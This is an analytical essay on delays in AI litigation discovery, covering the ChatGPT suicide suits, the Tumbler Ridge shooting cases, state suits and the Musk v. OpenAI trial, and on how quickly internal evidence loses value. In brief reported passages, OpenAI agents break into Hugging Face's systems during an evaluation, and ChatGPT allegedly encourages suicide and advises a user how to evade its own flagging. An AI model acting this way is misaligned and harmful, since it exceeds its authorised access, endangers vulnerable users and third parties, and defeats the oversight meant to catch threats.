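In the New York Times case, Wilf-Townsend's main example of delay, some of the delay came from a dispute over users' conversations. OpenAI had preserved tens of billions of ChatGPT logs, and the news organisations suing it first asked for 120 million. They then accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI changed its position and proposed to search the sample by keyword and hand over only the conversations related to the plaintiffs' work.

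Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this in November. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, as Lee reported in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). The judges reasoned that even conversations with no copied articles could show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers, which matters to the fair use defence. They accepted that users have a sincere interest in privacy, but thought that the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and the existing protective order were enough to protect it.

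More than two years after the suit began, the parties were still arguing about what OpenAI had to hand over. The order was a success for the plaintiffs, but the logs went to their lawyers, not to the public. The logs are also conversations between users and ChatGPT, so they contain little evidence of how OpenAI's managers weighed risks.

Discovery in one suit can save time in another. In May 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs the testimony three of its executives had given in Musk's case, according to Weld's *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers could then read what the executives had said under oath without first having to question them.

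In December 2024, authors suing OpenAI in California asked a judge to make the company produce documents about models still in development. OpenAI objected that producing them would be burdensome and that they were not relevant, according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. If a company wins this kind of argument, a lawsuit over one model will mostly yield documents about that model, even if the company releases newer ones during the case.

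Some other AI cases have moved more slowly, and others more quickly. A group of artists sued Stability AI and other makers of image generators in January 2023. In September 2026, Judge William Orrick postponed the hearing on whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger class and whether he can decide the case without a trial. It is now set for 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after the suit began. The artists had asked for the change, as PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) noted, so the defendants are not responsible for all of the delay.

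At the other extreme, Musk's companies brought an antitrust suit against OpenAI and Apple in Texas in August 2025, the same month the Raines sued. A jury is due to hear it on 15 March 2027, and the judge told the parties to expect a trial of no more than three or four days, according to Infobae. The wait of less than 19 months is a little over half the national median of 33.7 months for civil cases that reach trial. But the plaintiffs are rich companies with a single dispute, and nobody has to coordinate dozens of families. Apple settled confidentially and left the case in September 2026.

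Judges can also order companies to produce documents much sooner if a party shows a reason to hurry. In October 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to produce some documents on an expedited schedule in a trade secrets suit brought by Apple. The judge called Apple's concern that evidence might not survive "well-taken" (Schliep, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*, 2026).

### Families who already have the chats

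Plaintiffs in the injury cases have sued quickly. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in August, about four and a half months later, in what their lawyers at Edelson PC (2026) call the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. Suzanne Adams's estate took about four months to sue, and Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used the Character.AI chatbot app, took about eight. The Wan family took more than eight months and the Nelson family more than eleven.

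A family that gets into a dead relative's chatbot account can often read the whole history at once. Smokers and people who drank contaminated water had no comparable record. The dated transcripts may show quite precisely when the chatbot's behaviour changed. CNA reported that Nelson's parents allege ChatGPT at first refused to advise their son on drugs and began to do so after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. Their complaint made this apparent difference between two models public before OpenAI had produced any documents.

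The Mathias Habib case shows how much a complaint alone can make public. Mathias, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His parents allege that ChatGPT led him over three months from the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius towards nihilism, and that it did nothing to alert anyone when he asked it on 30 March about ending his life, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The family sued on 14 October, less than six months after he died, though they say they had no information for three of those months while Lebanese investigators examined his devices.

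OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from the consumer app in February 2026, so Mathias's last conversations almost certainly ran on a newer model. If so, OpenAI cannot answer this suit by saying that GPT-4o is no longer available. The family's account is still an allegation, and transcripts alone cannot show what caused a suicide.

A complaint also tends to quote the worst passages. OpenAI accused the Raines of quoting selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. It denies responsibility for Adam's death, and in its answer it attributed any harm in whole or in part to his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The public cannot easily judge between these accounts while the full record is secret.

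Access to the transcripts also depends on whether the victim was the user. Adams's estate could not get her son's full chat history from OpenAI, because he was the user and she was not. A woman who sued OpenAI on 9 April 2026 was in a similar position. She said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. A judge told OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Eight days is unusually fast, but the judge was dealing with a claim of immediate danger, and the order covered only one man's chats, not OpenAI's safety files.

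All these intervals leave out people whose injuries take longer to recognise, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022 and GPT-4o in May 2024. For example, a family may put a relative's delusions down to illness and only later look at his chats. The average gap between harm and lawsuit will probably grow as such cases arrive, though the transcripts should keep it well below the 38 years that passed in the DuPont case.

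### State officials and legislators

State attorneys general can demand documents before they sue, so they may already have read some of OpenAI's documents. The Florida Attorney General's office said in its June 2026 complaint against OpenAI that it had investigated the matters it alleged. That investigation may have turned up internal records or relied largely on public information, and the state does not have to reveal which.

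Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share the same outside lawyers and large parts of their complaints are identical, but each state filed in its own courts (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not, particularly to parents. The states cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged violence, suicide or delusions, or gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

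Much of this resembles the states' case against Meta. That complaint quoted internal records, though, while the new ones draw heavily on whistleblowers' statements and OpenAI's own publications. The states use these sources to argue that OpenAI knew of the dangers and kept releasing models without enough testing. Internal documents could support or undermine that claim, and the states will presumably ask for them.

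Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It did so three months after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. No other count in these cases concerns AI as close to the frontier. Hugging Face had announced the attack within days and OpenAI had published its own report in August, so discovery played no part in bringing the incident to light. The lawsuit may still force OpenAI to disclose records that it left out of its report.

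Besides money, the states have asked for orders barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In September, Florida asked the judge in its case to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in November. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had already paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that state policies should cover the whole industry.

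In November a group of nonprofits went further and asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing the most advanced models. They relied on public warnings by the companies' leaders and on reported incidents. Such suits can put a question about current models before a judge within weeks. But a judge may be reluctant to grant such a drastic order on public statements alone. If the judge wants internal evidence first, the case will have to go through the usual discovery process.

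Legislators can act before discovery produces internal documents. In October 2025, less than a year after Garcia sued, California passed a law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and allows injured people to sue. A state senator had introduced the bill in January 2025, three months after Garcia's complaint and before Adam Raine died, and Garcia spoke in favour of it. Legislators had her allegations and other public reports, but no important internal documents from her case.

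About two weeks after the Raines sued, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. Answers to such orders are usually confidential. If the companies included internal test results, the FTC could have read them within a year of Adam's death, while the public and the Raines' lawyers still could not. Regulators may therefore see internal documents much sooner than everyone else.

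### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The Raines' suit against OpenAI was the only one of its kind for a little over two months, until two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more in California's courts in November 2025. On 14 November they petitioned to combine all eight. Five of the cases concerned deaths, and two of the people who died were under 18, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which cautioned that the petition is a partisan document.

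The lawyers argued that the cases involved the same defendants, the same product and even the same version of it. They expected to go through terabytes of data and question many of OpenAI's employees. Separate judges might also give conflicting orders.

Judge Stephen Murphy heard the petition on 30 January 2026 and granted it. His written order of 3 February created a coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431, with 12 cases. The plaintiffs had listed one more, which Murphy declined to include for lack of proper notice. This is probably why Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13.

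OpenAI supported the petition. Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, which represents Adams's estate, opposed it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Edelson PC had filed both of their suits. The Raines had sued first and had the most to lose by waiting for others. OpenAI had already asked to pause proceedings, and Murphy cancelled the hearing on that request because his order made it unnecessary.

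He stayed all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. The parties still had to discuss in good faith any discovery requests that OpenAI had not fully answered, but nobody could file a motion about them, so a plaintiff who thought OpenAI was withholding documents could not ask a judge to intervene. OpenAI also could not press further challenges to the complaints.

By 4 August 2026, six months after the stay began, trial judge Ethan Schulman had approved the plaintiffs' proposed leadership of four co-lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a steering committee of six, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned that he would change the team if its members failed to cooperate. The stay may have been considerably shorter than six months, since he must have taken over before he could approve the team. Even so, the plaintiffs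 were still settling who would lead their side almost a year after the Raines sued.

The group had 19 cases when one of its co-lead lawyers announced her appointment in Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. By 1 December 2026 it had 33, including the Habib suit, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Press coverage up to that date mentions no trial date or order on what OpenAI must produce, although Schulman may well have set deadlines that journalists did not report.

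New cases can slow a proceeding, as the judge in the social media MDL warned, but these may also widen it to cover more than one model. The original petition covered eight cases about a single version of ChatGPT. If the Habibs' suit concerns a later model, their lawyers can ask for documents about that model, and lawyers for the other families may be able to compare the safety work done on the two models.

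The parties also dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service. If the court agrees, the families could not sue under strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, but they could still claim negligence. A judge ordinarily limits discovery to what is relevant to the remaining claims, so a ruling for OpenAI might also reduce what it has to hand over about ChatGPT's design.

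### Disputes over courts, secrecy and settlement

Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court in December 2025, about three weeks after his mother's estate sued in state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the case or pause it until the state case ended. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, as Legal Newsline reported. He said the two cases raised different questions, since a chatbot that led a man to suicide did not necessarily cause him to kill someone else. Resolving OpenAI's request took more than three months.

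The Tumbler Ridge suits have faced several kinds of delay. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police. The first families had sued by May, and 30 more suits followed on 2 September, according to Field's *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* (2026). That month OpenAI asked for a court in British Columbia to hear the case.

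In November OpenAI also asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss all 41 suits. Its lawyers argued that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech and that the company had no duty to warn the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). They added that none of the more than 10,000 messages in the account mentioned the school, and that its use had dropped from about 30 messages a day to about three in the months before the attack.

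OpenAI wants the full account history to stay sealed, arguing that releasing it could harm the Canadian police investigation. British Columbia's government and the school district, which are also suing, objected that this would hide more than 4,000 pages and proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, has asked the judge to open the records. On 17 December, she is due to hear that request and the dispute over the choice of court.

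There is good reason to keep some of this secret while police investigate a mass killing. But OpenAI has used the account's contents in its defence, and outsiders cannot check its description against the full record. The families sued within about three months, but ten months after the attack the public still cannot read the main piece of evidence.

The eight states and Florida instead sued in nine separate state court systems, though speed may not have been the reason. A single coordination order therefore cannot stop all their cases. OpenAI may face nine sets of requests for similar documents, and the fastest judge could make evidence public long before the others. Separate cases also cost more, and some courts may grant OpenAI stricter protective orders than others.

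Garcia's suit was the leading chatbot injury case for more than a year. In May 2025 the judge let her main claims go ahead after considering at length whether an app like Character.AI is a product, as Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* describes. The case settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. By then, nearly two years after her son's death, Garcia had helped change California's law, and the public had a detailed complaint and a useful legal ruling but very little from the company's own files.

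Bartz also ended in a settlement, but only after the plaintiffs had put Anthropic's records before the judge and he had described them in a ruling. For disclosure, the stage at which a case settles therefore matters at least as much as the fact that it settles.

### The models that appeared while the Raines waited

Four models set a new record on Epoch AI's capability index between Adam Raine's death and his parents' suit, according to Epoch's tables. The total since his death had reached eight by the coordination order of February 2026 and 17 by early September. These figures cover all developers and count variants of a model separately. They also include cases in which a developer beat its own record, so they rise faster than the number of times a different developer took the lead. Epoch sometimes revises its scores, which could change the count slightly.

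The figures overstate how quickly the evidence in this case became outdated, because new records by Anthropic or Google did not change which models ChatGPT's users were talking to. Paying subscribers could still choose GPT-4o for almost six months after the Raines sued. But a regulator concerned with the most capable systems was already several models behind when the suit began.

If the Raines' case had moved as quickly as Bartz, OpenAI's internal documents would have become public by June 2026, four months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. At the pace of Kadrey, they would come out in February 2027, which is 22 months after Adam's death and about a month after OpenAI is scheduled to shut down the last API versions of GPT-4o.

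## Which facts in internal documents expire and which last

The files the Raines' lawyers want from OpenAI probably contain GPT-4o's test scores and emails about whether to release it. By the time the files become public, the scores may interest only historians. But a regulator might still learn something about the company's next release from an email in which a manager overrules the people who ran the tests.

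For a regulator, a fact expires when it no longer helps anyone make decisions about the company's current models, even though it remains true. GPT-4o's scores from May 2024, for example, will not change.

### Four kinds of fact

Test results for a single model expire fastest. A test measures how often one version of a model fails under set conditions, such as how often it explains a method of suicide to a tester who claims to be writing a novel. A developer can make the result obsolete by replacing the model, or by retraining it or changing its filters under the same name. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and soon had to withdraw it. Test scores from March would have been a poor guide to the model people were using by the end of April.

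Safeguards and written policies last longer because they usually cover several models at once. They include the filters that block certain answers, the rules for closing an account and the procedure for reporting threats to the police. They expire when the company rewrites them, which often happens after a scandal. Outsiders tend to notice the change because companies like to announce new safeguards. The old version is then mainly useful for comparison, such as finding which promises the company has dropped.

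Much of a company's safety culture consists of who has formal authority to delay or overrule a release, whether staff dare to use that authority, and how rivals, investors and deadlines affect their judgement. Facts about these things expire when the people in charge leave, the board gives the authority to somebody else or the pressure eases, not when the company launches a new model.

People who want to hold a company responsible care most about what it knew and when. An email that proves managers knew about a danger in 2024 will prove it just as well in 2034, but it can suddenly lose its legal value when the deadline for suing passes. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* that Musk lost his case against OpenAI because he had sued too late. The evidence about the company's conduct therefore could not help him. For a regulator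 who wants to predict a company's behaviour, what managers knew and ignored in 2024 is a useful guide to 2027 only if the company still makes decisions in much the same way.

### A rough measure of the decay

A simple formula helps to show where critics and defenders of discovery disagree:

remaining value = sum of w × 2^(−t/h)

Here w is the weight a reader gives to a fact, t is the disclosure lag and h is the fact's half-life, the time in which it loses half its value. For illustration, the table assumes half-lives of six months, 18 months and five years, which nobody has measured. The table omits what the company knew and when, because that has no natural half-life.

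| Kind of fact | Assumed half-life | Value left after 8 months | Value left after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results for one model | 6 months | 40% | 2% |
| Safeguards and written policies | 18 months | 73% | 25% |
| Who may delay or overrule a release | 5 years | 91% | 66% |

The public waited about eight months to hear of Meta's chatbot test in the New Mexico case, and nearly three years for the plaintiffs' brief in the social media MDL. If a reader gives all three kinds of fact equal weight, 68% of their total value remains after eight months and 31% after three years. Facts about who decides account for more than two thirds of that 31%.

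The two sides need not argue about the half-life of test results, because doubling it to a year raises the three-year total only from 31% to 34%. The half-life of written policies matters more. The total is 25% if that half-life is nine months and 39% if it is three years. But officials seldom have to guess it, since they can usually compare an old policy with the current one.

Nobody can look up how long a company's decision-making habits last. A critic might say one year, because staff in the AI industry often change jobs, while a defender might say ten. The three-year total would be 13% under the first assumption and 36% under the second. After eight months, the totals would be 59% and 70%. The disagreement about how long a safety culture lasts therefore matters much more when courts are slow, since it changes the total by 23 percentage points after three years and 11 after eight months.

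The formula treats expiry as a steady risk. A half-life of six months means that a fact has about an 11% chance of ceasing to apply each month, and one of five years means about 1%. But real companies change in jumps, often after a disaster. Some documents are also older than the harm. The tests OpenAI ran before it launched GPT-4o were 11 months old when Adam Raine died, so applying the formula to them means adding 11 months to the lag.

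### Two accidents at NASA and two at BP

The best-known evidence that bad habits last is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather because they feared that rubber seals in the boosters would fail in the cold. NASA's managers disputed the advice, Thiokol's managers reversed it, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission found that NASA had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and had come to accept the damage. The officials who gave the final approval did not know that the engineers had objected.

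In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. Foam had hit shuttles before without causing a disaster, and the managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and again all seven people aboard died. The investigators devoted a chapter of their report to the accident's resemblance to Challenger and concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the first accident.

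An engineering report on the seals that failed in 1986 would not have helped protect Columbia's wing. But the commission's account of how managers treated warnings still described NASA 17 years later, when many of those managers had left. NASA had tried to change after Challenger by grounding the shuttles for 32 months and creating a safety office at its headquarters. The Columbia investigators found that the shuttle programme still controlled much of the money for safety work, so the people checking the programme depended on it for funding.

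An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005. Investigators found that BP had cut costs and treated a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe, although counting falls and cuts is a poor measure of explosion risk. A new chief executive took over in 2007 and promised to focus on safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP was leasing, killed 11 people. Managers had visited the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious personal injury. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated both disasters and criticised the same reliance on injury rates.

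These cases are weaker evidence than they appear. They are famous because the failure recurred, and the investigators of each second disaster knew about the first and could look for similarities. An organisation that fixes its habits may never have a second disaster, so nobody writes a report on its success.

The NASA and OpenAI cases help to test the assumed half-lives. If the half-life of such habits were five years, half of the organisations with a given failing would still have it after five years, and about one in ten after 17. Both cases fit a five-year half-life, and neither shows that the true figure is longer. If the half-life were one year, only about one organisation in 130,000 would still have the failing after 17 years. The NASA case is hard to reconcile with a half-life that short, at least for a large, long-established agency. OpenAI is very different. It had fewer than 800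 employees when its board fired Altman in November 2023 and several thousand by 2026, and most of the newcomers would have learned its habits only recently.

### Organisations that changed faster

Workplace research suggests that safety culture often changes slowly, even when managers want it to change. Researchers surveyed staff in Michigan's intensive care units before and during a large safety programme in the 2000s. Over two years, the average share of staff who rated their unit's attitude to safety as good rose from about 43% to 52%.

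Small groups can change much sooner. In an experiment published in 2002, the psychologist Dov Zohar had supervisors receive weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety. The supervisors began to do so more often, and minor injuries fell and stayed lower, while groups without feedback hardly changed. But Zohar's supervisors had bosses who wanted safer work. If the chief executive is ignoring warnings, it is unclear who would give the feedback.

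Whole organisations have also changed quickly after a disaster. In April 1963 the US Navy lost the submarine Thresher with 129 people aboard. By the end of the year it had set up SUBSAFE, which requires inspectors to certify the parts that keep water out before a submarine may dive to its full depth. The Navy has since lost only one submarine, Scorpion, in 1968, which it had not fully certified. Korean Air had several fatal crashes in the late 1990s, and Delta suspended its partnership with the airline in 1999. The next year, Korean Air hired a former Delta executive to run its flight operations. It had no fatal crash in the next two decades.

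In both organisations, somebody gained the power to stop an unsafe operation, or an outsider made it expensive to go on as before. The Columbia accident investigators pointed to SUBSAFE as an example NASA could learn from. A reader of an old internal document about an AI developer can therefore ask whether a similar change has happened there since. If so, the document may be much less useful than its age suggests.

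### What Musk's trial put on record

Musk v. OpenAI gave the public its most detailed look so far at how a frontier developer makes decisions, and it moved quickly for a case of its size. Musk dropped an earlier state lawsuit and filed the federal one on 5 August 2024, according to Schrager in the Daily Journal. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who also oversees the social media MDL, refused to stop OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure while the case was pending but offered an early trial. Both sides agreed to it (Tong, 2025, *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year*). The trial opened on 27 April 2026, less than 21 months after the federal filing, which is well below the median for her district.

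Even on this schedule, much of the evidence was old. The events in dispute ran from 2015, when OpenAI started as a nonprofit, to 2025, when a recapitalisation changed Microsoft's stake in the company, as Piedmont Exedra reported. But much of the testimony about Altman's leadership concerned the period up to November 2023, when the board fired him and took him back days later. Jurors heard about his removal about two and a half years after it happened.

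The judge also limited testimony about safety. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Witnesses could mention safety when it bore on whether OpenAI's leaders had been honest and had kept to its charitable purpose. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and paid expert for Musk's side, was still able to describe the danger of a winner-take-all race. But OpenAI never had to give a full account of how it tests models, so the trial was not an audit of its safety work.

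The least disputed evidence was about OpenAI's need for money. In 2017 its software beat a top player of the video game Dota 2, and its founders saw that further progress would need far more computing power than donors could buy, so they began to discuss a for-profit company. Associated Press' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* recounts that Musk wrote in 2018 that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Altman told the jury that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough to build safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He and Musk disagreed bitterly about who wanted control, but both described the same need for money. That need grew over eight years and many models. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and was preparing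 to sell shares to the public.

The testimony about oversight was much more contentious. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), former board member Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 without any communication with the board. Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she now works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him.

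Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman, the chief executive, had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip an internal board that reviews models before release. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). If Murati is right, OpenAI had a written procedure in 2023 and Altman misled her about whether it applied. A regulator who read only the procedure would have thought the board was harder to bypass than it was.

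Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. He asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. Because he was answering a hypothetical question, his reply is not evidence that Altman released the model without a review.

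Other witnesses described a wider pattern. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, confirmed that his 2023 memo to the board accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Helen Toner, a former director, said Altman had resisted the board's oversight. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) also reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever later signed a letter asking for Altman's return, to try to save the company from being destroyed. Murati had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive too. Sutskever's and Murati's evidence is more credible because they did not simply want him gone.

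Altman denied misleading anyone at the company or trying to deceive the board, and said "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" led to his removal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial, says Musk wanted control* (2026). He also accused Musk of doing "huge damage to the culture" by ranking researchers and threatening to fire those who did not produce results quickly. Altman said this approach did not work for the kind of research OpenAI later did successfully. If he is right, the company dropped at least one harmful practice after Musk left in 2018, which is evidence that one leader's departure can change a company's culture.

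The jurors never had to choose between these accounts because Musk had missed the deadline. The testimony is still stronger evidence than the allegations in a complaint, since the witnesses were under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge them. It mattered to a regulator in 2026 that Altman and Greg Brockman still ran the company, while most of the insiders who criticised them had left. Almost nobody by then would have had a use for GPT-4 Turbo's test scores.

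### The week of testing before GPT-4o

The dispute over GPT-4o's launch shows that questions about pressure to release a model can outlast the model. In complaints filed in November 2025, families allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. They say Altman learned that Google would present its Gemini model on 14 May 2024 and ordered OpenAI to launch GPT-4o a day earlier. According to IBTimes UK, they also say that several senior safety researchers resigned in protest and that the company's preparedness team, which assesses severe risks, later conceded that the process had been "squeezed".

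An OpenAI spokesperson told the Washington Post in July 2024 that the company had not cut corners on safety, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for staff. That may be compatible with the claim that testing was rushed, because it could still have covered everything OpenAI thought necessary. To settle the matter, a judge or jury would need the original testing plan, the messages that changed the date and any objections from staff. If those records still exist, OpenAI probably has them.

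Journalists who talked to employees made the basic claim public two months after the launch. Discovery would add proof of who shortened the schedule and why. That proof could be useful long after GPT-4o is gone, because OpenAI still competes with Google and may again have to choose between testing longer and launching first.

OpenAI itself described a somewhat similar decision a year later, after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. It said some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because users who tried it seemed to like it. It called this the wrong decision. If the families prove their account of 2024, OpenAI will have put a launch ahead of its testers' work twice in about a year, which would look more like a habit than an accident. But the company published its 2025 mistake within days and promised to give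 testers' impressions more weight, which a firm with a hopeless safety culture would probably not have done.

### Who decided not to call the police

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs make a related claim about a decision unrelated to a model release. In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning". The plaintiffs allege that the company's investigators judged her a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). According to the 30 complaints filed in September 2026, the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One plaintiff says Lehane or someone under him made the decision and Altman approved it.

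This plaintiff made the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a person believes but cannot yet prove. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said he himself oversees the investigators and the legal department, and he denied that politics or public relations played any part.

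His reply addresses who made the decision more directly than what the investigators advised. Both sides could be partly right, since the investigators may have recommended calling the police and someone outside Lehane's team may have rejected that advice for reasons unrelated to publicity. Altman has apologised for the failure to alert the police, but his apology does not identify who made the choice. Emails and meeting notes from June 2025 would probably show who did.

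The public will get the chat logs much sooner. On 3 December 2026, two weeks before the scheduled hearing on the subject, Judge Corley ordered them released on 8 December, just under ten months after the attack, with narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons. She found that OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons for secrecy, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Neither the RCMP nor British Columbia's government had asked her to seal the logs.

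The logs mostly contain facts that expire quickly. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* recounts a September report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present violent scenarios as fiction so that OpenAI's systems would not flag her again. If that is accurate, it is a serious failure, but OpenAI can answer that a newer model refuses such requests. It cannot point to a newer model to answer who overruled its investigators. The logs may help show how obvious the threat was, but they cannot show who at OpenAI weighed it.

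British Columbia's privacy commissioner has had trouble getting the more lasting facts. After the shooting, the commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and practices and about its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar. The office says OpenAI did not comply, so it opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. By the end of October, OpenAI had asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner is mainly investigating how ChatGPT uses personal information, so the answers may not reveal who made the decision about the police either.

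### New rules, and who has the power to stop a release

AI developers have changed a good deal since most of the events in these lawsuits, and some of the changes make older documents less useful. Murati, Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who voted to fire Altman, have left OpenAI. So has Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team that studied the risks of highly capable AI. She testified that OpenAI decided in 2024 to dissolve her team and another that worked on keeping AI under human control, according to Piedmont Exedra. Members could apply for other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her continue her work.

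A document from 2023 about the powers of either team would now be out of date. But the departures do not show that the habits changed. Several of the people who left had objected to how OpenAI made decisions, while Altman and Brockman stayed. Campbell was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced. If people who object tend to leave, turnover may make a company's habits last longer.

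The clearest change in formal authority came in September 2024, four months after GPT-4o's launch. OpenAI announced that a board safety committee that did not include Altman would have the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This looks like the kind of reform that worked for the US Navy, and it weakens any prediction based on how Altman handled releases in 2023. But the committee depends on the company's staff for information. Murati's testimony, if true, shows how a chief executive could bypass a review board without abolishing it. Records of the committee's meetings would show whether it has ever stopped a release that managers wanted.

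The new committee would not necessarily have helped in Tumbler Ridge, because its power covers releases, not calls to the police. After the shooting, OpenAI said it had improved how it assesses threats and detects people who return after a ban. These are changes to safeguards and written procedures. Kwon's statement in September suggests that the investigators and lawyers still report to him, so the dispute over who made the 2025 decision is still relevant to how OpenAI would handle the next such case.

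Anthropic has changed its written rules more openly. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. A 2025 internal memo on how to apply the old pledge would therefore be out of date. Yet Anthropic's leaders adopted both versions, and no outsider could make them keep the first. Emails about why they dropped the pledge would be more useful than its text, because they might show how much pressure from rivals it takes for the company to change its rules.

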